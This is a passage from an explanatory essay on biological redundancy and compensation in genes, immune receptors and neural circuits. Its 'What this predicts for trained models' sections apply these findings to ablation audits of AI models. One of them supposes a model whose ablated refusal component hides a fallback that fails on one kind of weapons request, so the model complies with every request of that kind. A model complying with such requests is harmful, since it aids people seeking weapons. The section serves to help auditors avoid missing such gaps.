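Feedback can explain some triggered compensation, but probably not the emilins' response. If a protein normally inhibits a related gene, losing the protein makes that gene more active. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of the mouse protein RPL22, which normally inhibits the related gene Rpl22l1. When researchers deleted Rpl22, Rpl22l1 became more active and protein production continued normally. Because this kind of feedback responds to the missing protein, a knockdown should trigger it too, but the emilins responded only to the mutation.

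El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied mutations that made related genes more active, in six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes. For four of the fish genes, they injected normal mRNA into the mutant embryos, which let them make the missing protein. The related genes stayed as active as before, so the lack of protein was not what had triggered their increased activity.

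The group traced the response to the mRNA itself. The process, known as transcriptional adaptation, seems to work like this:

1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in the gene, and the cell copies the faulty gene into mRNA.
2. The cell's quality-control machinery detects the early stop and breaks the mRNA down.
3. The breakdown affects the nucleus, where genes with a similar sequence become more active.
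4. If one of those genes can do the missing gene's job, the animal may look normal.

El-Brolosy and colleagues tested the second step by both preventing and causing RNA breakdown. When they disabled upf1, a gene that the quality-control machinery needs, the mutant mRNA survived longer and the related genes no longer became more active. When they injected normal embryos with RNA that cells quickly break down because it lacks a protective cap, the related genes became more active. A version of the same RNA that resisted breakdown had no such effect.

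The researchers also made mutants with no mRNA to break down, by deleting either the whole gene or the region where copying starts. In these mutants, most of the related genes they measured stayed at their normal level, and the animals often did worse than mutants with an early stop signal. Fish with no egfl7 gene had pronounced blood vessel defects, and their emilin genes were only mildly more active. Because these defects appeared without a knockdown reagent, they are the strongest evidence that the original knockdown had revealed a real function, which was masked in the healthy mutant.

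Serobyan, Kontarakis and colleagues found the same pattern in a worm (*Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2020). In three mutants, each with a different early stop signal in the muscle gene unc-89, the mutation had no obvious effect. A fourth mutant, which lacked a large part of the gene, including the region where copying starts, grew slowly and could not produce viable lines. A related gene, sax-3, was more active in the first three mutants but not in the fourth.

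Their work on another gene shows why studying only normal animals can miss this kind of fallback. Worms normally use the gene act-5 in the intestine and a close relative, act-3, in the throat. To see where act-3 was active, the researchers attached its control region to a gene for a red fluorescent protein. In normal worms, only the throat glowed. In worms with an early stop signal in act-5, the intestine glowed too. A catalogue of every gene active in a healthy intestine would therefore not have included act-3.

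The third step was the least understood until recently. In mouse cells, at least half of the genes with sequences similar to the mutated gene became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes, so something must match the fragments to their targets. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies a protein, ILF3, that links the decay of the faulty RNA to the increased gene activity. The researchers disabled genes across the whole genome of human cells to see which ones the response depended on. ILF3 binds RNA, and they found it concentrated on the RNA of the genes that become more active. Artificially bringing ILF3 to that RNA increased the genes' activity. They also found short RNA fragments that could start the response when introduced into cells, if their sequence matched the target.

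When a gene is deleted and related genes become more active, however, they do not always replace it. Serobyan and colleagues point out that some of the genes that respond may be unable to do the deleted gene's job. The response may also be limited to certain stages of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports that mutations in the gene for amyloid precursor protein made related genes more active in human cells that were starting to become neurons, but that the response was undetectable at a later stage. Salanga and Salanga describe zebrafish with a mutation in nid1a that were too short for their first three days and then caught up as related genes compensated, whereas fish with a knockdown of the same gene stayed short.

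### Where the dispute stands

Off-target effects explain the difference between knockdown and knockout for some genes, and compensation explains it for others. Salanga and Salanga are sympathetic to compensation but still attribute many of the differences to off-target effects. For egfl7 and bag3, the evidence for compensation is much stronger. Much of the work on the mechanism comes from Didier Stainier's laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Heart and Lung Research, but Diofano's group in Ulm found the same dependence on upf1. Ma and colleagues (2019) studied a zebrafish gene whose knockdown produces a small liver, and they also linked compensation to the machinery that detects faulty mRNA.

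A knockout can also appear to have no effect because it did not remove the function. Salanga and Salanga describe two bacterial genes that remained toxic after mutations that should have scrambled their proteins. One group suggested that the scrambled sequences encoded hidden proteins with the same effect. Alexander Mankin offered a simpler explanation, that the cell could start reading at another point and still make a working protein. Researchers should therefore check that the original part has stopped working before they look for a backup.

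Compensation and failed knockouts make a part look less important than it normally is, while off-target damage makes it look more important. Agreement between two methods is therefore stronger evidence than a large effect from one.

### What this predicts for trained models

If trained models resemble organisms in this respect, ablating one component will often make it look less important than it is, and ablating some pairs together will do far more damage than their separate effects suggest. The yeast figures suggest that this will happen with around 2% of randomly chosen pairs, and more often when both components contribute to the same task. The prediction fails if the effects of ablations on a model's behaviour nearly always combine as independent effects would.

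The share of a model's components that seem to do nothing should also fall as auditors use more varied prompts. In yeast, the share of gene deletions with no apparent effect fell from about 80% to 3% when they were tested under a wider range of conditions. A model's components may have fewer specialised uses than a cell's genes, which would make the fall smaller. But if the share hardly changed across very different tasks, the components that seem to do nothing would probably be unused or have backups that work on all of those tasks.

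The result should also depend on the method of removal. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mouse cells that had stopped dividing but could start again if researchers then removed the gene Rb1. Cells from mice that had lacked Rb1 from the beginning could not, at least partly because a related protein had become more abundant. Ablating a component while a model runs is closer to the sudden loss, since the weights cannot change in response. Training the model further after the removal lets the weights adjust, so the lasting damage should be smaller.

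Ablation can also cause a kind of off-target harm, because setting a component's output to zero can give later components an input they never encountered in training. Yavuz's comparison with 12 random neurons is a partial check on this. Setting them to zero had almost no effect, so zeroing neurons is not harmful in general, but zero may still be unusually disruptive for the particular neurons under test. Trying several replacement values, as geneticists try several kinds of knockdown, would make such disruption easier to detect.

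## How does the immune system rely on overlapping parts?

Many different immune receptors can respond to the same target, and one receptor can respond to many targets. Immunologists often call both "degeneracy", but only the first fits the definition of different parts performing the same function. The usual name for the second is cross-reactivity. The first depends on the second because the number of receptors is limited, so several can respond to each target only if each receptor responds to many targets.

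### Why T cells must cross-react

T cells are white blood cells that detect infection by recognizing peptides, short pieces of protein that other cells display on their surface. Molecules called MHC hold the peptides in place. Each T cell has one kind of receptor, which it builds by joining pieces of genes partly at random. For many years, the standard theory was that each T cell responded to a single peptide.

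Sewell (2012), in *Why must T cells be cross-reactive?*, explains that the 20 amino acids can form more than 10¹⁵ peptides that MHC molecules could display. If each of these needed its own T cell, the T cells would weigh more than 500 kilograms. A person has about 10¹² T cells, with fewer than 10⁸ different receptors among them. These receptors have to cover nearly all possible peptides because microbes evolve much faster than their hosts and would soon exploit any gap. Mason (1998), in *A very high level of crossreactivity is an essential feature…*, had already argued that each T cell must respond to about a million peptides.

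Protection requires slightly less than assumed above, because a microbe has many peptides and a T cell that responds to any one of them can start a response. But there are ten million times more peptides than receptors, so even if every microbe had a hundred usable peptides, the shortfall would be 100,000-fold.

Wooldridge, Ekeruche-Makinde and colleagues (2011), in *A Single Autoimmune T Cell Receptor Recognizes More Than a Million Different Peptides*, estimated the number for one receptor. They took a T cell clone called 1E6 from a patient with type 1 diabetes, in whom it responded to a ten-amino-acid piece of the protein from which the body makes insulin. There are about 10¹³ peptides of that length, far too many to test separately, so the researchers worked in two steps:

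1. They exposed the cells to 200 mixtures of peptides. Each mixture had one amino acid fixed at one position and random amino acids everywhere else. The responses indicated which amino acids the receptor tolerated at each position.
2. They drew 60 peptides at random, favouring the amino acids that had done well, and tested each one separately. They then corrected the estimate for having favoured likely matches.

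Of the 60 peptides, 22 activated the cells more strongly than the insulin peptide did. One was over 100 times as potent, although it differed from the insulin peptide at seven of its ten positions. Wooldridge and colleagues estimated that about 1.3 million peptides were within a factor of 100 of the most potent one, and about 60,000 within a factor of ten.

The researchers acknowledge that their extrapolation from 60 peptides can only be accurate to within an order of magnitude. It also comes from a single clone, 1E6, which they chose to illustrate how far cross-reactivity can go. Sewell, one of the researchers, cites other experiments in which single clones also responded to more than a million peptides.

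### Why a cross-reactive receptor looks specific

A receptor that responds to a million peptides still responds to only a tiny fraction of possible peptides. Its chance of responding to a random ten-amino-acid peptide is about one in ten million, so a researcher who tested one peptide a minute would wait about 20 years for a response. If MHC molecules can hold one peptide in a hundred, the chance rises to about one in 100,000 for peptides that can appear on a cell.

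Ishizuka, Grebe and colleagues, in *Quantitating T Cell Cross-Reactivity for Unrelated Peptide Antigens*, checked nearly 30,000 combinations of receptor and peptide and found one cross-reaction. This is consistent with Mason's claim that each receptor recognises many peptides, because at a rate of one in 100,000 they should have expected either none or one. In reply to Mason, Borghans and de Boer (1998), in *Crossreactivity of the T-cell receptor*, agreed with that claim but noted that the response looks specific if we measure the fraction of receptors that respond to any one peptide. An auditor who tests a neuron on a few thousand inputs could likewise conclude that it has one job when it has many.

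### Many receptors for one target

The same rate also gives a rough idea of how many different receptors respond to one peptide. *Estimating the Diversity, Completeness, and Cross-Reactivity of the T Cell Repertoire* (Zarnitsyna, Evavold and colleagues, 2013) includes one estimate that a mouse has around 20 million different T cell receptors. If one in 100,000 responds to a given peptide, about 200 receptors respond to it. Direct counts in the mouse spleen range from 15 to 1,500 different cells per peptide.

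Zarnitsyna and colleagues also calculate the chance that a microbe escapes every receptor. If p is the fraction of receptors that respond to any of the microbe's peptides, and R is the number of different receptors, the chance is approximately

P = e^(−pR).

The harm from deleting receptors at random depends on how many respond to a given microbe. For LCMV, a virus that infects mice, the fraction that respond, p, is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 800 of 20 million receptors. Deleting half the receptors at random leaves about 400 that respond, and the virus's chance of escaping them all is effectively zero either way. If only one receptor in ten million responds to some other microbe, that microbe has a 14% chance of escaping all 20 million, and deleting half of them raises the chance to 37%.

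Researchers have reduced the variety of T cell receptors in mice by giving all of an animal's T cells the same version of one of the receptor's two chains. Zarnitsyna and colleagues report that these mice have weaker responses but can still control infections.

Edelman emphasised the overlap among antibodies, which reflects a trade-off between specificity and range. If each antibody fitted only one target, the body would need an impossibly large stock of them, but an antibody that fitted everything could not distinguish a microbe from the body's own tissue. In a workable stock, each antibody fits more than one target but not every target.

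T cells face the same trade-off, but their receptors are fixed, whereas the cells that make antibodies can improve them by mutation during an infection. Sewell therefore expects that the receptors responding to a microbe will rarely be the best possible ones. He also considers cross-reactivity a plausible cause of autoimmune disease, because a T cell that responds to a microbe may also respond to one of the body's own peptides. The 1E6 clone can kill the cells that make insulin, even though about a million other peptides activate it at least as well as the insulin peptide.

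### Signals with shared receptors

Immune cells influence one another through signalling proteins called cytokines. *Cytokines in Cancer Immunotherapy* describes cytokines as redundant because several can have the same effect. Since they are different proteins, this overlap is degeneracy. Much of it comes from shared receptor parts. According to *Structural Understanding of Interleukin 6 Family Cytokine Signaling and Targeted Therapies*, more than ten cytokines signal through the receptor part gp130. Some also need a receptor part of their own that only certain cells have. Two cytokines can therefore have the same effect on one cell while only one of them affects its neighbour.

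Blocking a single cytokine can work poorly as a treatment when another cytokine has overlapping effects. *Blockade of IL-1 family cytokines in the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis* reports that blocking either IL-1α or IL-1β alone has had limited success against atherosclerosis, where the two overlap. Researchers have since shown that an antibody against a receptor part shared by the whole IL-1 family can block all of the family's signals at once.

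Deleting a shared receptor part does much more damage. People with mutations in a part used by IL-2, IL-7, IL-15 and other cytokines have severe combined immunodeficiency, as *Molecular and cellular factors determining the functional pleiotropy of cytokines* describes. Mice without the receptors for certain interferons, another group of cytokines, develop more spontaneous cancers. But such deletions are weaker evidence of degeneracy than the double knockouts in flies and yeast, because each cytokine might have its own essential function. Losing several would then be very harmful even if none could replace another. To rule that out, researchers also need to delete the cytokines one at a time and find little effect.

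Researchers also need to know all the routes a signal can take. *More and more pleiotropy within the IL-6 family of cytokines* (Rose-John and Jones, 2024) discusses the discovery that human IL-6 can signal through the receptor for IL-11. A researcher who had blocked only the usual IL-6 receptor might have wrongly assumed that IL-6 could have no effect.

### A part that seemed central

Toll-like receptors (TLRs) detect molecules common to many microbes. Humans have ten kinds, and nearly all of them depend on two proteins inside the cell, MyD88 and IRAK-4, to pass on their signals. Most receptors of the IL-1 family depend on these proteins too. Tieri and colleagues compare this arrangement to a bow tie, in which signals from many inputs pass through a narrow knot before spreading to hundreds of genes. Deleting MyD88 should therefore be much worse than deleting any one receptor.

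In mice, MyD88 does seem to matter against almost all pathogens. *Experimental and natural infections in MyD88- and IRAK-4-deficient mice and humans* (von Bernuth, Picard and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the experiments and listed 46 pathogens that grew faster in mice without MyD88 than in normal mice (27 bacteria, eight viruses, seven parasites and four fungi). Of these, 33 also killed more of the mice without MyD88 than normal mice. Tieri and colleagues go too far in calling such knockouts fatal, since the mice survive until researchers infect them.

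People born without working MyD88 or IRAK-4 are vulnerable to far fewer microbes. The review describes 76 patients, most if not all of whom had encountered mycobacteria, viruses and fungi. None of these microbes had caused an invasive infection, meaning one that spreads into normally sterile parts of the body such as the blood. The patients' invasive infections were bacterial, and *Modeling MyD88 Deficiency In Vitro Provides New Insights in Its Function* attributes more than 85% of such infections in these patients to three species.

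Despite the narrow range of infections, 30 of the 76 patients died, all by the age of seven. Survivors became less vulnerable as they grew up, and many had no further invasive infections after they stopped taking preventive antibiotics. *Pyogenic bacterial infections in humans with MyD88 deficiency* (von Bernuth, Picard and colleagues, 2008) found that this improvement was not due to remaining MyD88 function in the patients' cells. Antibodies and T cells built up through earlier infections and vaccines may have protected them instead.

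The damage from losing a shared part also depends on where that part sits in the pathway. MyD88 passes its signal to NF-κB, a group of proteins that switch genes on. *Toll-Like Receptor Signaling in the Establishment and Function of the Immune System* notes that inherited defects affecting NF-κB lead to a wider range of infections than defects in MyD88 or IRAK-4. One likely reason is that signals can also reach NF-κB without going through MyD88.

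### Why the test environment matters

Mice and humans may differ, but von Bernuth and colleagues think the method of infection is the more likely explanation. Researchers often injected the microbes into a mouse's blood or abdomen, and in a few experiments into its brain. People mostly encounter microbes in smaller numbers and by ordinary routes. A fallback that can deal with a few inhaled bacteria may fail against an injection into the blood. The mice were also inbred, so if one lacked a fallback, the others probably lacked it too.

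Patients' medical histories have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the microbes that the patients happened to meet. By 2012, the evidence suggested that people could do without MyD88 and IRAK-4 for defence against viruses, and perhaps for survival after adolescence. *Humans with inherited MyD88 and IRAK-4 deficiencies…* (García-García, Pérez de Diego and colleagues, 2023) reports on 22 unvaccinated patients, with an average age of about 11, who had caught the new coronavirus. Sixteen had pneumonia, ten of whom had dangerously low oxygen, and one of the 22 patients died, aged 23. The patients' odds of needing invasive ventilation were about 75 times those of people of the same age in the general population.

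Doctors may have been more likely to report patients who became seriously ill, which would inflate these figures, but the explanation does not depend on them. TLR7 detects the virus's genetic material and, through MyD88 and IRAK-4, triggers certain blood cells to release interferon. If either MyD88 or IRAK-4 is missing, those cells do not detect the virus properly. Even this vulnerability was limited, since none of the patients who caught the Omicron variant had pneumonia.

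Two earlier findings had suggested that TLR7 and two related receptors had a function not yet apparent from patients' medical histories. Patients' cells did not respond when researchers stimulated these receptors, although the patients seemed to resist viruses normally. Natural selection had also removed mutations from the genes for these receptors more strongly than from those for other TLRs, which suggests that losing them had been harmful in the past.

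### What this predicts for trained models

Yeast deletions that looked harmless in one medium had effects in others, and the immune evidence also shows that a fallback can work in nearly all conditions and still fail in a few. Suppose a component helps a model refuse dangerous requests, and when an auditor ablates that component, a fallback still handles 99% of those requests. The refusal rate falls by only one percentage point, so the auditor may conclude that the component hardly matters, even though the model now complies with every request in the remaining 1%. If those requests all concern one kind of weapon, the auditor cannot tell from the average what the component was for or where the fallback fails.

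Like the experiments on mice, a test made up only of that kind of request would mislead in the other direction, by making the component look essential to refusal in general. Breaking the results down by type of request would avoid both mistakes, but only for the types the auditor had thought to include. Failures after an ablation should cluster in particular kinds of input. This prediction would be wrong if they were usually scattered evenly across all kinds.

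## Can two neural circuits behave alike and still fail differently?

One individual can also have a fallback that another lacks, even when the two behave the same way. Some of the clearest evidence comes from neural circuits, groups of connected nerve cells that together produce a behaviour. One of the best understood drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It keeps working after researchers remove it from the animal, so they can record from its cells one at a time.

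The circuit produces a pattern called the pyloric rhythm, which in lobsters repeats about every 1.5 seconds. Three groups of neurons fire in turn:

1. The pacemaker neurons fire a burst on their own, without any outside signal. While they fire, they inhibit the other two groups.
2. When the burst ends, the inhibited neurons rebound. A neuron called LP recovers first and fires.
3. The PY neurons recover later, fire, and inhibit LP. Then the pacemaker neurons fire again.

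### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. Their computer model had one neuron for each group and seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their membrane currents, for a total of 150 combinations of neurons. Four of the connections could have five strengths and the other three could have six, so each combination of neurons gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 circuits. The researchers simulated all 20,250,000 circuits.

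In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total, but they included all 150 combinations of neurons. Among them, six of the seven connections were found at every strength the researchers had tried, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

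Two standard deviations is a wide margin, so these circuits might have had noticeably different rhythms. To check, Prinz and colleagues picked three circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Even within these groups, most connections ranged in strength from zero to the maximum. The choice of pacemaker was more constrained, because it largely set the speed of the rhythm.

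The settings still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. A connection can be strong in one working circuit and absent from another only because the other settings differ too. Measuring that connection alone would therefore not show whether a circuit worked.

The model shows that many settings could produce the rhythm, but real animals might use only a few of them. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings from crabs and lobsters in which the same identifiable neuron had membrane currents several times larger in some animals than in others. They also cite an experiment in which a neuron offset a change in one kind of membrane channel by changing another. These findings support variation within neurons, but the model's settings varied most widely in the connections between them. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether animals really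 build their circuits with such different settings. The model is also simplified and leaves out two types of neuron, so its percentages are a poor guide to how much lobsters vary.

### Equal at rest, unequal under stress

Prinz and colleagues tested their circuits under one set of conditions. They point out that a real circuit must also work when chemicals in the animal's body alter its neurons and connections, and that this requirement could rule out some of the settings that had passed.

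Heat can make two circuits that behave alike fail differently because it speeds up some processes in a cell more than others. Suppose a circuit's output is the sum of two currents. In one animal the currents are 8 and 2, and in another they are 2 and 8, so both outputs are 10. If warming doubles the first current and triples the second, the outputs become 22 and 28. If the circuit's rhythm fails above 25, it survives in the first animal and stops in the second.

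Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, describes experiments on real animals in Eve Marder's laboratory. As the temperature rose, the pyloric rhythm remained stable in some animals but not in others. The kind of stress also matters. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, researchers altered 100 model circuits that had different settings but similar outputs. They found that the rhythm tolerated changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons' own currents.

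The most complete demonstration comes from a sea slug, *Tritonia diomedea*, which swims away from danger by repeatedly bending its whole body. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* (2014), Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz cut a nerve connecting the two sides of the brain in 11 slugs and gave another 11 sham surgery that left the nerve intact. Before surgery, the two groups swam equally well.

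After the cut, one slug could no longer swim, while another made five bends, one fewer than the uninjured slug paired with it. Among the injured slugs, the standard deviation in the number of bends rose from 21% to 64% of the average, while in the sham group that percentage hardly changed. According to a later review, *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*, the cut stops about half of all slugs from swimming.

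Sakurai and colleagues traced the difference to a neuron called VSI, which must fire for the slug to swim. VSI can start its signals at either of two sites, one near its cell body and one on the far side of the connecting nerve. Cutting the nerve leaves only the near site. Another neuron, C2, inhibits VSI at the near site, much more strongly in some slugs than in others. In slugs with strong inhibition, the near site can't produce enough signals by itself. While the nerve is intact, the far site makes up for this and the slug swims normally.

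To test this explanation, the researchers used an electrode to imitate a stronger connection from C2 to VSI in isolated brains, which still produce the swimming pattern. With the nerve intact, the extra inhibition did not change the number of bursts VSI fired. With the nerve blocked, it increased the average loss of bursts from 25% to 58%. When the researchers instead cancelled the inhibition with the nerve blocked, the number of bursts returned almost to normal. Cancelling it with the nerve intact also added bursts in six of nine preparations, so the connection has some effect in uninjured brains too.

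The researchers could tell which slugs were vulnerable by recording from inside an uninjured brain, but not by counting its bursts. In five of 69 brains, all of VSI's signals started near the cell body, and these brains lost significantly fewer bursts after injury than those in which every signal started at the far site. This supports the earlier suggestion that an auditor can, in principle, find a standing backup by examining an intact model. But the auditor would need to know what to look for, and these researchers already had a detailed wiring diagram.

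*Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit after Lesion* reports that the slugs' injured circuit recruits neurons from outside the usual swimming circuit. Slugs that recruited more of these neurons recovered better. The strength of one connection affects how badly a slug is hurt at first, whereas recruitment, a form of triggered compensation, affects how well it recovers. A test immediately after the injury would therefore measure something different from a test some time later.

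### When brief silencing does more harm than permanent damage

Neuroscientists can disable a brain area permanently by destroying it (a lesion) or briefly by silencing its neurons with a drug or light. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that brief silencing did more harm than a lesion in two species, even though the lesion is permanent.

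Researchers in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat solved the task with its own precise sequence of paw movements. In earlier work, the laboratory had destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats, an area on the brain's surface that neuroscientists had thought was necessary for learned movements. The rats still performed the sequence when they returned to the task five to ten days later. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette, in *Creatures of habit* (2015), that deeper brain regions must be able to store and carry out such sequences.

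But when Otchy and colleagues used the drug muscimol to silence part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, the rats performed much worse. The drug directly affected a far smaller volume than the lesions had, yet it impaired the skill more. Stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill.

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that Ölveczky's group discovered the discrepancy by accident. Ölveczky had damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy that part completely to see what would happen. Ten days later, without practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

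The group found the same pattern in zebra finches, which learn a single courtship song. An area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which the birds need to produce the song. After the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds sang normally when they started singing again two days later. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of a young finch. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

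There are two ways to explain the disagreement between silencing and lesions:

- The brain normally uses the area for the skill, and something else takes over after a lesion. Silencing then gives the better picture of the area's normal role, because it leaves no time for a replacement.
- The skill depends on other areas, which stop working properly when their usual input suddenly disappears. A lesion then gives the better picture, once those areas have had time to adjust.

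Otchy and colleagues call a brain area "instructive" if it supplies information that the behaviour needs and "permissive" if it only helps other areas keep working. A permissive area is like a radio's power supply. Unplugging it stops the music, even though the music doesn't come from it.

For the finches, the evidence favours the second explanation. The researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain, and removed more than 80% of it in four birds. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the birds' first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day they sounded normal. The pattern of activity in HVC during song had also returned by the third day. Most of that recovery happened overnight, when the birds were not singing, so practice can't explain much of it.

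In a simulation, the group represented HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons failed to fire and the chain often stopped early. When each neuron adjusted its sensitivity to restore its usual level of activity, the chain ran to the end again. Real birds also cut their songs short and sang more slowly after the lesion, as the simulation had predicted.

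Other areas that send signals to HVC might have taken over from Nif. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (Trusel, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by destroying Nif, two of these other areas and a fourth area involved in song, all in the same birds. The song again got worse only temporarily. A remaining input from the thalamus seems to help birds start their song but not to determine which syllable comes next.

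A finch can recover its song even though the circuit has not returned to its earlier state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in finches' HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some of the HVC activity recorded when the birds were not singing remained abnormal.

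The case of the rats is less certain, because researchers had not yet identified the circuits that carry out the lever presses and so could not record them recovering. The argument assumes that a brain can't transfer a learned skill to another circuit without practice, which is plausible for such a precise sequence. The sea slugs are a reason for some caution, since their brains bring in neurons from outside the circuit after an injury, although their swimming is instinctive. Rats also need the motor cortex to learn the sequence, and tests of a finished skill would miss that role.

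### An area the brain uses but can do without

Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, doubt that recovery after a lesion is enough to show that an area was merely permissive. Brains can change so much that another circuit could take over even an instructive area's job. Silencing and lesions have disagreed in several other experiments, and the pattern varies:

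| Brain area and task | Brief silencing | Permanent lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Rat motor cortex, timed lever presses | Severe impairment | Normal when tested 5–10 days later |
| Finch Nif, courtship song | Severe impairment | Normal within about two days |
| Whisker area of the cortex, touch task | Impairment | Recovery in about two days, with practice |
| Mouse auditory cortex, telling tones apart | Impairment that persists during prolonged silencing | Recovery within hours |
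| Mouse visual cortex, detecting faint patterns | Severe impairment | Substantial but incomplete recovery |

The last three rows come from Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, who ran the visual experiment themselves and designed a way to separate the two explanations. They trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a striped pattern, and made the pattern fainter until the mice missed it. Then they used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1), the main area of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes, in three stages:

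1. For six days, they silenced V1 on a third of the trials. The mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns on those trials.
2. For the next six days, they kept V1 silenced throughout each session. By the first full day, the mice were detecting patterns about as well as they had without silencing.
3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The mice became worse on those trials again, on the very first day.

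If V1 were merely permissive, the areas that performed the task would have adjusted to its absence during the second stage, and occasional silencing should then have done little harm. Because the harm returned, Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use V1 for the task and switch to other areas only when it is unavailable for long enough.

In the second stage, the mice did about as well at the start of a session as at the end of the previous one. If an adjustment in the other areas had worn off between sessions, when V1 was working normally, the mice should have started each session badly and then improved.

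A more serious weakness is that continuous silencing reduced V1's activity by only 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. The mice with lesions also recovered much of their ability, which is partial evidence against this explanation. Other areas can therefore support much of the ability, but it is unclear whether the mice relied on those areas alone while V1 was silenced.

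Silencing either V1 or Nif impairs behavior, and animals largely recover after losing either one, but the two areas seem to play different roles. V1 seems to be part of the circuit that normally performs the task, though another circuit can take over, while Nif seems to provide input to the circuit that produces the behavior, which is disrupted when that input is suddenly lost. Brief silencing and a lesion were not enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers also had to record from the area downstream, as Otchy and colleagues did, or restore the missing area and silence it again.

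### Several brain systems for one task

Researchers can't silence areas of the human brain so freely, so for a long time they relied on two other kinds of evidence. If people with damage to an area could not perform a task, the area seemed necessary for it. If scans of healthy people showed a set of areas becoming active during the task, those areas seemed sufficient. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts how researchers hoped to combine the two kinds of evidence to find the areas that were both necessary and sufficient. Degeneracy ended that hope, because a task that people can perform in several ways may have no such area.

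*Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) explains why each method fails. Suppose two brain systems, A and B, can each support reading aloud. If healthy people use both at once, a scan shows A and B active, just as it would if reading required both. People with damage to A can still read using B, and vice versa. A researcher who studied only these patients would conclude that reading needs neither system.

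Their solution is to alternate between the two methods. In this example, researchers would scan people who can still read despite damage to A, and find B active. They would then look for people with damage to both. If these people can't read, A and B are probably the only systems. If some of them can, scanning them may reveal a third.

A patient's brain has usually had time to change since the injury, so activity in B could mean that B was always able to support reading or that it became able to afterwards. Studying these patients shows that a fallback exists now, but not whether anyone could have found it before the injury.

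Animal experiments can test the loss of two brain areas together, which is hard to find in patients. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that animals with a permanent lesion in one of these areas have temporary difficulty making these movements, while animals that lose both have lasting difficulty. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) also uses degeneracy to explain why two lesions can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This effect resembles the negative interactions between yeast genes.

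A task can also have a solution that the researcher did not intend. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to distinguish rising from falling tones. When both kinds covered the same range of frequencies, damage to the auditory cortex caused severe impairment. When the ranges only partly overlapped, the impairment was mild, because the animals could listen for the first or last frequency and ignore the direction. Their success in the second version shows that they could solve that test without the auditory cortex, but not that they could still hear direction.

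### What averages hide

If individuals produce the same behaviour in different ways, their average may describe none of them. Bernard illustrates this with an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4. Half of its answers are close to 2 and half to −2, so the average is about 0, which is not a square root of 4.

The same thing can happen with the settings of a circuit. Suppose a rhythm requires two connection strengths whose product is 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. The average strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so a circuit built from the averages would not work. Averaging the effects of an injury causes a similar problem. Blocking the connecting nerve in the slugs' brains reduced the number of bursts by 25% on average, but some brains lost most of their bursts and others lost hardly any.

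Models from separate training runs might vary in the same way, even when their scores are equal. An average ablation effect across several models could then be wrong for each of them, and an auditor could not assume that a new version of a model has the same fallbacks as the old one. This prediction is wrong if the same ablation nearly always damages models that behave alike about equally.

Stress should also separate models that score alike on ordinary tests. If the models resemble the slugs, their scores should spread much further apart after the same ablation or on unusual inputs. If the scores fall by similar amounts, equal behaviour is a better guide to equal robustness in those models than it was in the slugs.

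The finches also suggest that if a component only keeps later components in their normal working range, zeroing it should do much more harm than replacing its output with a typical value. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities fit this pattern, since zeroing them did much harm and replacing their outputs with typical values did not. If a component carries information specific to the question, either change should do harm unless the model has a fallback.

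Even if a model recovered fully from an ablation after further training, an auditor could not conclude that the missing component was unimportant. The mice learned to manage without V1, but they depended on it again as soon as it was available.

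## Does degeneracy help a system change, and do deleted abilities return?

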